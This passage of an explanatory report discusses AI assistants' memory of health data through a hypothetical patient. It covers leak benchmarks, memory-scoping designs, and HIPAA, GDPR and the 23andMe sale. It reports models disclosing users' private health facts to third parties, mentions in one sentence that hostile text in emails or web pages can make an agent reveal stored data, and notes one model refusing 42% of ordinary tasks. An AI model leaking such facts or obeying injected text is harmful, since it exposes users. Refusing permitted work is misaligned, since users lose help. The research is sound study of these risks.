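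The main measure, *Violation@5*, counts a fact as violated if the model revealed it in at least one of five runs of a task where it should have left it out. If each message independently reveals a fact with probability *p*, at least one of *n* messages reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 1% risk per message becomes a 63% risk over 100 messages. The second measure, *completeness*, is the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

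| Model | Violation@5 (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out more than half of what recipients needed. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the protected facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt at each, and 25.1% after 40 tasks with five attempts at each. The same prompt leaked different facts on different attempts, so Maria couldn't try the assistant once and rely on the result. Completeness stayed level but leaks increased as the researchers added more facts that a message didn't need, and an assistant that remembers for years accumulates such facts.

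Models often chose the right area of a person's life but the wrong details within it. In letters to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. One letter to such an office gave the date a doctor had raised the person's blood pressure medication. In the case closest to Maria's, GPT-5 wrote messages explaining a change in productivity to a performance review committee. The researchers recorded no leaks of health or mental health facts in these messages, but GPT-5 included 20.4% of the schedule details it should have withheld, so a model could omit the word "depression" and still tell Maria's manager where she goes on Thursdays.

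These figures are biased in both directions. The judge counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so it missed hints. Running each task five times exaggerates the risk for someone who sends the first draft. GPT-5 wrote the labels and also took the test, which may have made its results look better than they should.

When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to include only necessary information, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering leaked less than the standard version, and its answers were almost as complete.

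### Newer models and agents that send messages

Later tests show wide differences between models. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 models access to an invented person's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps, then set them 117 everyday tasks. On average, the models disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% of tasks and included everything the recipient needed in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything needed in 96.6% but disclosed something inappropriate in 98.3%. Because the researchers had searched for tasks that made other models fail, the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often leaks happen in daily use. The tests used data in apps, not long-term memory, but in both cases the model must decide what to pass on.

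Their most useful finding came from requiring three of the models to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing anything. Among the tasks the models attempted, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages with everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. This looks better than the CIMemories result, where caution made responses less complete. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4, one of the three, which refused 42% of the tasks without the instruction. A separate model that censored finished drafts also cut leaks, but it had no information about the task and removed so much that only 22.5% of messages remained adequate.

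Commercial products also leak remembered facts. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, created accounts for invented people with 83 personal facts each and had Gemini, Google's assistant, send emails for them. Gemini put 59 of the facts into at least one email although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation, including severe anemia, emergency surgery after a miscarriage and blackouts from drinking. It mostly protected identifiers such as government ID numbers, so its safeguards seem to recognise sensitive numbers better than sensitive diagnoses. Because the prompts were designed to draw facts out, the test shows that such leaks can happen but not how often they do. Hostile text hidden in a web page or an email can also make an agent reveal stored data.

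A memory can be unwelcome even when Maria is the only reader, as when her prescription comes up in a chat about a wine tasting. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each paired with memories from unrelated areas of life. The researchers asked each question three times and counted a failure if any reply used a memory that didn't belong. The median model failed on 53% of the questions, though the researchers had again selected difficult cases.

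They also tested whether models used relevant memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of unwanted recall, 4%, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher rate of unwanted recall, 18%, but failed to make full use of helpful memories in only 2% of cases. For Maria, a missed memory could be the sertraline note on the day she asks about ibuprofen, so the model with less unwanted recall is not necessarily safer for her.

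Training can make a model less likely to disclose information inappropriately. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, reprints the abstract of an experiment in which training on only 700 invented examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without hurting task performance. *It Takes Two* (2026) compares methods on the CIMemories profiles, using a small model with four billion parameters. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the protected facts, compared with about 21% after reinforcement learning and less than 5% after a new method in which the model learns from its own outputs. Training for other goals can undo such gains. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model tuned to be more helpful may reveal private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

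### Five designs that limit where a memory goes

An operator can also restrict which memories the model receives or where its output may go, so that less depends on the model's judgment.

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate health memory | Health facts entering any other chat, including the one where Maria drafts the email | Useful warnings outside the health space |
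| Project-only memory | The same, for chats she keeps in one project | She must set it up and remember to use it |
| Permission for each use | The assistant consulting her records before she agrees | Frequent prompts; a yes to reading does not limit what the reply says |
| Confirmation before data go to another service | The assistant sending a health fact on its own | She may approve without reading; it misses drafts she copies and sends herself |
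| Storage on her own device | The operator holding a central copy that it could lose, sell or hand over | Harder syncing and backup; the fact still leaves the phone if the model runs on a server |

ChatGPT has or had a version of the first four. Separation, whether in the old Health Project or in a project that Maria sets up herself, best keeps her health facts out of the email to her manager, because the model can't reveal a fact it never receives. But if Maria keeps her half-marathon training in another project and asks there about ibuprofen for her knee, the model wouldn't have the information that she takes sertraline, so it wouldn't warn her about the risk of bleeding from taking both.

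OpenAI offers four permission levels for connected records: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions (the default) and allow all actions, which it marks as an elevated risk. The levels sort actions by risk, and none lets Maria limit the use of her prescriptions to checking medicines. They also don't control the saved memory that she takes sertraline, which came from an ordinary chat and falls under the memory settings.

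OpenAI's help page describes another check for actions in connected services that could disclose health information, such as sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. Safeguards compare the sharing with the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. This could stop the email if ChatGPT sent it through a connected account. To be useful, the confirmation would have to show Maria the sentence at issue and ask something like, "This tells your manager that you have depression. Keep it?" If it only asked her to approve the email, she could easily miss the disclosure. A specific question also suits the many facts for which CIMemories found no agreed norm, since only Maria can say whether her manager is also a friend.

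Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the user's device and releasing only a protected version for each task. They would also require consent, a password or a PIN for other risky categories. A model small enough to run on the phone would not need to send the facts anywhere. In CIMemories, the smallest Qwen models leaked more than larger ones, but *It Takes Two* suggests training could make up for some of that difference.

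Assistants also differ in how much they store. When Jarin and colleagues told five products the same invented facts without asking them to remember anything, ChatGPT stored 81% and Claude 31%. Storing less limits every later use but makes the assistant less personal. Claude's list of memories also matched its answers to direct questions about each fact, while ChatGPT's answers revealed many facts missing from its list. Copilot and Gemini listed no memories, and users can't restrict memories they can't see.

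### Sorting memories by purpose and recipient

A gentler method than complete separation is to group saved memories by topic. Many assistants place all saved memories in the model's context as one plain list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped the list under headings such as health, employment and finance. Across seven models, this cut unwanted recall by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the models missed slightly fewer useful memories. The gain is modest, and the model still receives every memory.

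Filtering the list reduces unwanted recall more, but it also makes the assistant miss more helpful memories. When Hannoon and colleagues passed on only memories whose embeddings closely matched the question, unwanted recall fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. The billing clerk's search had the same weakness, which can be dangerous in medicine. A question about a sore knee may not match a memory that the person takes sertraline, yet taking ibuprofen with sertraline increases the risk of bleeding. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model choose the memories instead, unwanted recall fell from 50% to 31%, and missed memories rose from 19% to 27%.

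An operator could instead label each memory with its permitted uses. Ding and colleagues call these limits *scope*, meaning the users, tasks, tools, times or groups for which a stored item may be used. Maria's sertraline note could carry the label "medicine checks, in any chat, for Maria only". The software would supply the note when she asked about ibuprofen in her running project, and withhold it when she drafted a message to someone else. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that similarly limits an agent to the data its task requires.

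Memories derived from a note would have to carry the same label as the note. Otherwise the software could withhold the note from the manager but still reveal a memory drawn from it, such as "avoids ibuprofen because of medication." A model would write most of the labels and make mistakes, especially with memories that belong to two areas of life, where Hannoon and colleagues found that their headings tended to fail.

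### Why a company might prefer one shared memory

OpenAI had good reason to give up its separate health space, because most health conversations took place outside it. People don't sort their questions by topic before asking them, so a warning that works only in the health space will sometimes fail to appear. Studies cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* found that ChatGPT users value being remembered, even though it strains their sense of privacy.

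The company also has its own reasons to prefer a single memory. One memory is simpler to build than several with rules between them. An assistant that knows more about Maria is more useful to her and harder for her to leave, and chats that draw on her records may now help to improve OpenAI's models. If a health fact reaches her manager, she suffers most of the harm, and the company may never hear about it.

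Remembered health facts are most useful in replies to Maria herself, particularly about medicines. A remembered diagnosis seldom helps in messages to other people, and she can add it if she wants to. An operator could keep one shared memory and still leave health facts out of any message to someone else unless Maria asks for them. She would then occasionally have to type a sentence about her health that the assistant could have supplied.

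## Who owns the data: access, export and sale

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR makes the assistant's memories Maria's property, though she would probably call them her data. Both laws give her rights against whoever holds the data, such as a right to see it and, in some cases, to take a copy elsewhere. In the United States, state law governs ownership, and *Much Ado About Data Ownership* (Evans, 2011) found that most states had not clearly settled it.

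A few states have laws on who owns medical records or genetic information. New Hampshire makes the medical information in a licensed facility's records the patient's property, while South Carolina makes the physician the owner of the records. Evans cites a list of four states that recognize property rights in genetic information: Alaska, Colorado, Florida and Georgia. Texas now gives people a property right in the results of consumer DNA tests. These laws deal with medical files and DNA, so none of them makes Maria the owner of a remark that a chatbot saved.

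### Would ownership give Maria more control?

People who want patients to own their data have two aims. Privacy campaigners want patients to be able to veto unwanted uses. Others, such as the law professor Mark Hall, want patients to be able to license their complete histories to companies that would compile them, which would make the data easier to obtain. *Property Rights and Electronic Health Records*, an essay that uses New Hampshire as its example, argues that co-ownership by patients and providers would help with both privacy and the exchange of records.

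Evans replies that owners have less control than the campaigners imagine. The law often protects property with a *property rule*, under which nobody may take a thing without its owner's consent. But in many situations it applies only a *liability rule*, under which others may take the thing without consent if they pay a price that a court, legislature or agency sets. For example, a government can force the sale of a house to build a road. It can also restrict or take property to protect public health, sometimes without paying.

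If Maria owned her records, the state could still require her doctor to report an infectious disease. It could also take the records for medical research, including commercial research, because courts accept a wide range of projects as "public use". It would owe her their market value, which Evans says is arguably zero for data whose owner wants nobody to use it. HIPAA already works much the same way, requiring permission for some uses and making exceptions for public health and approved research. Evans therefore expects a data property law to reproduce the rules people already complain about.

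Ownership would improve on HIPAA in one respect. A government that takes property must show a public use, but under HIPAA a review board can waive consent for research without finding that it will benefit the public. Evans would fix this by amending the regulations.

Evans also doubts that ownership would make data easier to obtain. Raw records become useful only after someone has cleaned and linked them, which is expensive whoever owns them. Opt-outs can also bias a study of a whole population's records, whereas a typical drug trial needs 600 to 3,000 volunteers and can manage without those who refuse.

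Much of this argument concerns the power of governments, which the operator of a consumer assistant doesn't have. If Maria owned her memories, the operator would need a license from her, and she could refuse. In practice it would ask for the license when she opened her account, so her property right would have all the weaknesses of consent at sign-up. OpenAI's general terms of use already work this way. Users keep ownership of what they type and own the replies, and the company may use both to provide and improve its services.

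*Patient data ownership* (Liddell, Simon and Lucassen, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about British law. It argues that health information would need an extensive set of special rules, like those for copyright and patents, before it could work as property, and that the benefit would still be slight. In Maria's memory store, for example, her mother might claim the entry about dementia in the family. The company might claim "avoids ibuprofen because of medication", since its model wrote those words, although Maria supplied the fact behind them. A property law would have to decide between these claims, whereas several people can hold a right of access at once.

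### What a patient can see under HIPAA

Section 164.524 lets a patient inspect and copy the PHI in her *designated record set*. Section 164.501 defines this as a provider's medical and billing records, an insurer's enrollment, payment, claims and case management records, and any other records that a covered entity uses, "in whole or in part", to make decisions about individuals. This includes records that a contractor keeps for a hospital. A hospital currently has 30 days to respond and can extend the deadline once by 30 more. Gayed reports that the revised Privacy Rule halves the wait. A related section lets patients ask for corrections.

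HHS has not explained how the definition applies to an assistant's memory. For the assistant in Maria's hospital portal, the text suggests these answers:

| What the portal assistant holds | Can Maria see it? |
|---|---|
| Visit notes, lab results and prescriptions | Yes, as medical records |
| A summary that her doctor reads before a visit | Yes, because the doctor uses it to make decisions about her |
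| "Avoids ibuprofen because of medication" | Very likely, if it affects the advice she gets |
| Her chats about the half-marathon | Unclear, unless the hospital files them in her record or uses them in her care |
| Copies that staff use only to check the assistant for errors | No, because nobody uses them to make decisions about her |
| The log of who opened her file | Usually not |

*Health Care Privacy Law Takeaways for a Compliant 2026* (2026), a guide from the law firm Hall Render, describes recurring confusion in 2025 over whether patients can demand logs. Section 164.528 lets Maria ask for a list of certain disclosures, but the list leaves out those for treatment, payment and operations, so it wouldn't tell her that a billing clerk had read about her depression.

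HIPAA gives her no right of access to data held by a consumer assistant that she chose herself. Washington's health data law does, and it also entitles her to a list of the companies that received her data. Nevada's law entitles her to the list but not to a copy of her data. California's general privacy law gives consumers a right to see their data, and a 2022 opinion by the state's attorney general concluded that this includes a company's own inferences about them.

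Maria also relied on her right of access when she connected the hospital to the consumer assistant. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Bill to Expand Federal Oversight of Consumer Health Data*, S. 3097, as introduced, would have required a signed authorization to send records to third parties for purposes other than treatment, payment or operations.

### A patient who asked for the recording

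In 2026 a court in Washington State considered whether a patient may have the recording an AI tool uses to draft a doctor's notes. Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit in March with a doctor at The Vancouver Clinic. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor withdrew from her care. A tool called DAX recorded the visit and drafted a summary, which the doctor edits to produce the official note. Raphael asked the court to order the clinic to give her the recording.

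On 7 August the court ruled for the clinic. Washington's medical records law lets providers withhold information compiled solely for "administrative purposes", among others. The judge interpreted this as covering an institution's internal operations, including help with writing up a visit. Henry calls this one of the first such cases in the country in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article for the American Medical Association. The association, which had filed a brief supporting the clinic, compared the recording to a doctor's dictation or handwritten notes, which it considers temporary aids that don't belong in the medical record.

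The ruling interprets a state law, and other courts need not follow it. HIPAA has no exemption for administrative purposes, so a patient relying on section 164.524 would have to show that the clinic used the recording at least partly to make decisions about her. The association says that only the doctor's final note serves that purpose. A patient could reply that the software drafts the note from the recording. She might also want the recording because the note leaves something out, such as how the doctor ended the relationship. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that more lawsuits may follow.

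The comparison with dictation works less well for a tool that remembers. If the software kept the transcript and used it before Raphael's next appointment, the transcript would contribute to her care. A clinic that wants to treat recordings as temporary should make sure its assistant doesn't learn from them.

### Seeing and moving data under the GDPR

In Lisbon, Maria has broader rights. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask any controller, whether a hospital or a consumer company, for a copy of her personal data and for information such as why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it will keep it. The controller normally has one month to answer. In a 2023 German dental case (C-307/22), the Court of Justice held that patients are entitled to a free first copy of their records without giving a reason, even if they want it for a claim against the dentist. The GDPR has no general exception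 for administrative material, so a patient in Raphael's position would have a stronger case in Portugal. However, Article 15(4) also protects other people's rights, including the doctor's.

Derived memories fall under Article 15 too. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a model's notes on Maria are much the same. She is entitled to a faithful and complete reproduction of her data, so an operator couldn't answer her request with a summary page that leaves out details the assistant still uses. In another 2023 ruling (C-579/21), the Court held that a bank's customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had. Maria would learn less from HIPAA's list of disclosures.

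Article 20, on portability, is narrower. It lets Maria receive data in a machine-readable format and pass them to another company, but only data that she "provided", and only if the controller processes them by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. It therefore seldom applies to public hospitals. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities included data that a company observes, such as heart rates from a fitness tracker. They excluded data that a company infers, such as the result of a health assessment. Applied to Maria's assistant, the two articles give these results:

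| Item | Can she see it? (Article 15) | Can she move it? (Article 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Her message about the diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| A memory she dictated, "I take sertraline" | Yes | Yes |
| Readings from her watch | Yes | Yes |
| "Avoids ibuprofen because of medication" | Yes | Probably not |
| A note that her mood fell in the spring | Yes | No |

The usual justification is that inferences come from a company's own work, which competitors shouldn't get for free. That makes sense for a credit score based on years of research, but it is less convincing for a short note that a model wrote in a second from Maria's own words. Such notes also help make an assistant hard to leave, and portability is meant to make leaving easier.

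### The European Health Data Space

The *European Health Data Space* (EHDS), Regulation 2025/327, will give Europeans more practical access to their medical records. It entered into force in March 2025, but most of the rights that matter to patients start later:

- On 26 March 2027 the regulation begins to apply in general.
- On 26 March 2029 the patients' rights begin for patient summaries and prescriptions.
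- On 26 March 2031 they extend to medical images, lab results and hospital discharge reports.

From 2029, Maria will be able to view her prescriptions online immediately and for free, and download them in a common European format. She will also be able to add information to her record, see which providers have consulted it, and let a doctor in another EU country read it. She can hide all or part of the record from health professionals, who won't see that she has hidden anything, though they may still get access if her life is at risk. She could hide her sertraline prescription from the doctor who treats her knee, for example, but the doctor couldn't then take it into account.

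These restrictions apply to the health system's records, not to any copy Maria has already given to an assistant. The common format may lead to more such copies, since a company could build one import tool for the whole EU. A wellness app may add data to her official record only with her consent. Most of the regulation's rules on reusing health data for research, which include a right to opt out, also begin in 2029. The EU has chosen something close to what Evans describes, a mixture of individual control and public use without ownership.

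### Taking the memories to another assistant

If Maria leaves ChatGPT for a competitor, she can export her chat history as a file. The file includes the model's replies as well as her own messages, which is more than Article 20 requires. OpenAI also accepts export requests through its Privacy Portal and states that these include personal data used in Health, but it does not specify there whether that covers every memory the model has written.

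She can copy her list of saved memories and ChatGPT's summary of what it has learned from past chats. Both can leave out facts that ChatGPT still uses. In Jarin and colleagues' test, Copilot and Gemini offered no list to copy. The embeddings stay behind, but they would be of little use elsewhere because each company's software computes its own. She would have to connect her hospital and her watch to the new assistant herself.

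Maria can also transfer her memories informally by asking the old assistant to write down everything it remembers about her and pasting the answer into the new one. Anthropic's Claude has an import feature that works this way and supplies the wording of the request. This method can carry over derived memories, but the old model writes a new text, which may omit a fact or state a guess as if it were certain. For example, the answer might include "Avoids ibuprofen because of medication" but leave out sertraline. Without that fact, the new assistant could recommend another drug that interacts with sertraline and not warn her.

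The receiving assistant also has its own rules about what to keep, and may store much less than the old one. A pasted list doesn't show where each memory came from or how it may be used. If Maria had allowed the sertraline note to be used only for checking medicines, the new operator would receive the fact without that condition. A useful export would list each memory with its date, its source, whether Maria or the model wrote it, and the uses she had agreed to.

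Exporting data copies it without deleting the original. Until Maria closes the old account, two companies hold her diagnosis, and the file on her laptop is a third copy.

### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe is a good recent example of what can happen to intimate data when the company holding it fails. Customers mailed in saliva and received reports on their ancestry and their risk of certain illnesses. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri allowed the sale in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, which records what the company had told customers over the years.

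23andMe had warned in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that it might sell personal information in a merger or sale of assets, and that the statement would then bind the buyer. It also promised, in a summary in earlier versions, not to "sell, lease, or rent" individual data without explicit consent. Until December 2022, a separate notice for Californians stated in bold type, "we do not sell your Personal Information". Elsewhere on its website, the company repeatedly assured customers that they controlled their genetic information. It added the word "bankruptcy" to the privacy statement in 2022, and The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends consent sale* reported that millions of customers had not logged in since.

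In 2023 a hacker used passwords stolen from other sites to enter about 14,000 23andMe accounts, then exploited the site's feature for finding relatives to reach the data of nearly 7 million people, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026). Legal claims over the breach helped push the company into bankruptcy in March 2025. State officials urged customers to consider deleting their accounts, and so many tried that they faced long waits and disrupted access to the site, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Urges 23andMe Users to Consider Deleting Accounts Amid Bankruptcy* (2025). By early May, 1.3 million customers had asked to delete their data, according to Archer (2025), *23andMe Says 1.3M Customers Have Asked To Delete Data*. By the sale hearing in June, about 1.9 million customers,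 or roughly one in eight, had deleted their accounts, and about 13 million remained.

The drugmaker Regeneron won the first auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. TTAM, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, then won a final round with a bid of $305 million. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, and five kept up their opposition. Their genetic privacy laws require a customer's separate, express consent before a testing company transfers her data to others.

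The law professor Neil Richards, the court's independent adviser on privacy, could not say with certainty that the sale complied with the company's promises. He recommended asking each customer for consent before the transfer. If that was not done, he proposed that the buyer hold the data but not use them until the customer agreed. His least protective option was to notify customers and remind them that they could delete their data. Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, disputes the criticism of the company's promises, arguing that a promise not to share data with insurers or employers doesn't conflict with a sale in which a new owner takes the old one's place.

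Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025. Four of the judge's conclusions matter for anyone who entrusts health data to a company:

- Bankruptcy does not exempt a company from state privacy laws. 23andMe had argued that a permissive privacy policy was enough.
- Under the bankruptcy statute, the policy that counts is the formal one in force on the day the company files. Older versions and reassuring web pages do not.
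- The consent laws did not apply because of how the parties arranged the deal. 23andMe moved the data into a new company that it owned, then sold that company to TTAM. Walsh held that the laws did not cover the transfer to a subsidiary in this case, and that they did not regulate the sale of the subsidiary at all.
- The Texas property right gave customers no veto. Walsh read it as a right to take action, most simply by deleting the account, and held that a customer who does nothing is not exercising control.

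The last conclusion tests Evans's argument. Texans had a property right in their results, but in the sale it gave them about what other customers already had, the option to delete.

Walsh declined to require consent, partly because customers would deal with the same staff under the same policies. The parties could also have avoided the need for consent by reorganizing the company under TTAM's ownership without moving any data, but that would have cost perhaps $20 million more and brought fewer protections. TTAM had agreed to preserve customers' rights to delete their data and leave research permanently, not to share personal information with insurers, and to limit future sales. According to the Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory*, state regulators can verify that TTAM carries out deletions.

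This reasoning is practical, and customers probably did better than they would have in a sale to a stranger. But Walsh acknowledged that some people could not leave because they had lost their passwords, ignored their email or died. The ruling also relied heavily on the buyer being the company's founder, which will rarely be the case.

An appeals court refused to halt the sale, which closed in July 2025, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward* by Paul, Weiss, 23andMe's lawyers. California dropped its appeal the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025), but in May 2026 the state still described a separate challenge in the bankruptcy court as pending.

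The claims over 23andMe's 2023 data breach took longer to resolve. The New Hampshire Attorney General's *Attorney General John M. Formella Announces $18 Million Multistate Settlement with 23andMe* also mentions a $46.75 million class-action settlement. In July 2026 Walsh barred California from seeking damages from the company that remained after the sale, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). In October that company agreed to pay the state $6 million, subject to court approval. The deal preserves customers' right to delete their data, according to Smalley's *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (2026).

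### If Maria's assistant changed hands

OpenAI's health notice also says that the company does not sell users' personal data but may disclose it "in connection with a business transaction". After the 23andMe ruling, Maria shouldn't expect the promise not to sell her data to prevent such a disclosure. Unlike 23andMe's notice, OpenAI's doesn't say that a buyer would have to follow its terms.

Her memories would have less protection than a DNA test, since the genetic privacy laws in the case don't cover chats about sleep and sertraline. Washington's health data law doesn't treat a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as sharing if the buyer takes control of the assets and complies with the law. According to Loeb & Loeb, Richards thought such exceptions made a violation of state consumer health laws less likely. The substitute version of S. 3097 would require authorization for transfers.

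The buyer could later rewrite the terms, as a Petrie-Flom Center article (2025) points out about 23andMe. Where the law is weak, customers have only a policy that the new owner can change, according to testimony in a U.S. Senate hearing record. The FTC could still act if the buyer applied looser terms to old conversations, as it did against Gateway Learning.

The structure of the deal would matter in Lisbon too. If a buyer acquired shares in the operator, the controller would remain the same company and Maria's consent would continue to apply for the same purposes. If the buyer acquired only the data, it would be a new controller that she had never agreed to. Article 9 has no exception for business sales, and Germany's data protection authorities hold that health data can pass to such a buyer only with consent.

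An operator could settle much of this in advance by promising that any buyer must follow the terms under which Maria shared each memory. It could also tell her at least a month before a sale, with links to export and delete everything. Richards also suggested that 23andMe's buyer delete the accounts of people who hadn't logged in for years and didn't answer reminders, and let relatives delete the data of customers who had died. Both ideas would suit a health assistant, whose users may be ill or old.

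A small company might also close without finding a buyer. Maria would then lose the assistant that could warn her about ibuprofen, so she should keep her own list of medicines and allergies somewhere else.

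## What the law says must be deleted and what may be kept

When Maria asks the assistant to forget her diagnosis, she probably means every copy of it, but no single law covers them all. The rules depend on where she lives and who holds each copy, and some laws require a company to keep information she wants deleted.

### HIPAA and the hospital's records

HIPAA gives patients no right to erasure, according to *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*, a guide by the law firm Quarles. The closest right is amendment under section 164.526, which lets Maria ask the hospital to correct an entry. The hospital may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete. Even if it agrees, it only has to attach or link the correction, not delete the old text.

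The HIPAA Privacy Rule doesn't require hospitals to keep medical records for any set period either, and a hospital may destroy them when state or other law permits, according to HHS's *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent's health information*. Recording Law's *Medical Records Retention Laws by State* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists state retention periods from three years in Wyoming to 20 years for hospitals in Massachusetts. Maria's hospital has to keep the diagnosis and the prescription until the period in her state ends.

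It is less clear whether those laws cover what the hospital's portal assistant wrote. If her doctor read the assistant's summary before a visit, the hospital has good reason to treat it as part of her medical record. The hospital has much less reason to keep her chats about the half-marathon, and could delete them if she asked.

The company that runs the portal assistant does have a duty to delete, but Maria can't trigger it. The company's contract with the hospital must require it to return or destroy all PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers information the company created for the hospital as well as information it received, so derived memories are included. The duty applies to PHI "in any form", which should include embeddings.

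According to HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*, destruction isn't feasible when, for example, another law requires the company to keep the data. The company must then keep protecting the data and use them only for the purpose that makes destruction infeasible. A hospital that wants chats deleted sooner can write a shorter period into the contract.

None of this applies to the consumer assistant that Maria chose herself. No general federal law gives her a right to have its records deleted, so she depends on her state's law and the company's promises. California's privacy law, for example, lets consumers delete information that a business collected *from* them, and an operator could argue that this excludes the model's inferences.

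### Washington's deletion right

If Maria lives in Seattle, her position is much stronger. Under Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.040*, she can have her consumer health data deleted from every part of the company's network, on these terms:

- The company has 45 days from receiving her request.
- It may take 45 more if the request is complex, provided it explains the delay within the first 45.
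- For archives and backups it may take up to six months after confirming her identity.
- If it refuses, she can appeal. The company must answer in writing within 45 days and, if it refuses again, tell her how to complain to the attorney general.

Because the Washington law counts inferences as health data, the deletion request covers the inference "avoids ibuprofen because of medication" as well as her own message about sertraline. Nevada's law gives a similar right, but allows up to two years to delete data from backups.

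The company must also notify everyone with whom it shared the data, and they must delete it too. *Washington My Health My Data Act – Part 6*, a commentary on the statute, points out that this could hurt the person who made the request. Suppose Maria had the assistant send her list of medicines to an app that reminds her to take them. If she later asks the assistant to delete her health data, the app must also delete the list, although she still relies on the reminders. The company could reduce this risk by showing her, before she confirms, who would be notified.

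The deletion section of the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) contains no exception for legal claims or for records that other laws require a company to keep. The exemptions elsewhere in the act mostly concern information that other laws regulate, including PHI and some research data. Maria's request therefore covers the assistant's copy of her hospital records but not the hospital's own. A company may also use health data to prevent or investigate security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, but it must prove that this exemption applies.

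Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company that sells health data to keep the customer's signed authorization for six years, which can conflict with its duty to delete the customer's data on request. According to the Washington State Board of Nursing's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025), a company could meet both duties by blacking out the health details on the form.

### Article 17, copy by copy

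In Lisbon, Maria would rely on Article 17 of the GDPR. She would need one of the six grounds for erasure listed in the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

| Ground for erasure | Does it apply to Maria's diagnosis? |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | Possibly, if the purpose was checking medicines and she has stopped taking sertraline |
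| She withdraws her consent and no other legal ground remains | Yes |
| She objects to the processing and the objection succeeds | Mainly useful against uses that rest on legitimate interest, such as training |
| The controller processed the data unlawfully | Yes, if it saved the diagnosis without her explicit consent |
| EU or national law requires erasure | Only if there is such a law |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | No |

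The controller can still refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for one of five reasons: for freedom of expression and information; to meet a duty under EU or national law or carry out a public task; for public health, including care by professionals bound to secrecy; for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair; or for legal claims.

Maria's chat message asking the assistant to forget her diagnosis amounts to withdrawing consent for it. The operator can't then use its contract with her to justify keeping the diagnosis in her chat history, because a contract isn't an Article 9 exception. If she had complained that the assistant gave her dangerous advice, the operator could keep the relevant chats to defend itself, but it couldn't keep everyone's chats in case somebody sues.

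The same ground for deletion applies to the derived memory, "avoids ibuprofen because of medication". None of the five exceptions lets a company keep a text merely because its model wrote it. Maria's request was about depression, which the entry doesn't mention, so the operator has to decide whether the request covers the entry. If it can't tell, it should ask her.

Article 17 of the GDPR has no exception for backups and sets no separate deadline for them. The controller must erase the data "without undue delay" and, under Article 12, tell the person who asked what it has done within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The European Data Protection Board accepts that editing a backup can damage its integrity. In that case, it expects the controller to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup.

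The operator must delete its copy of the synced record, since it relies on her consent for that too. It must also stop the next sync from importing the diagnosis again. The hospital keeps its original because it never relied on her consent, and both its legal duty to keep records and the exception for health care apply.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires the operator to tell recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Unlike in Washington, each recipient then considers whether the law requires it to erase its own copy. For example, the reminder app could keep a list that Maria still wants it to have.

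### What European authorities found in 2025

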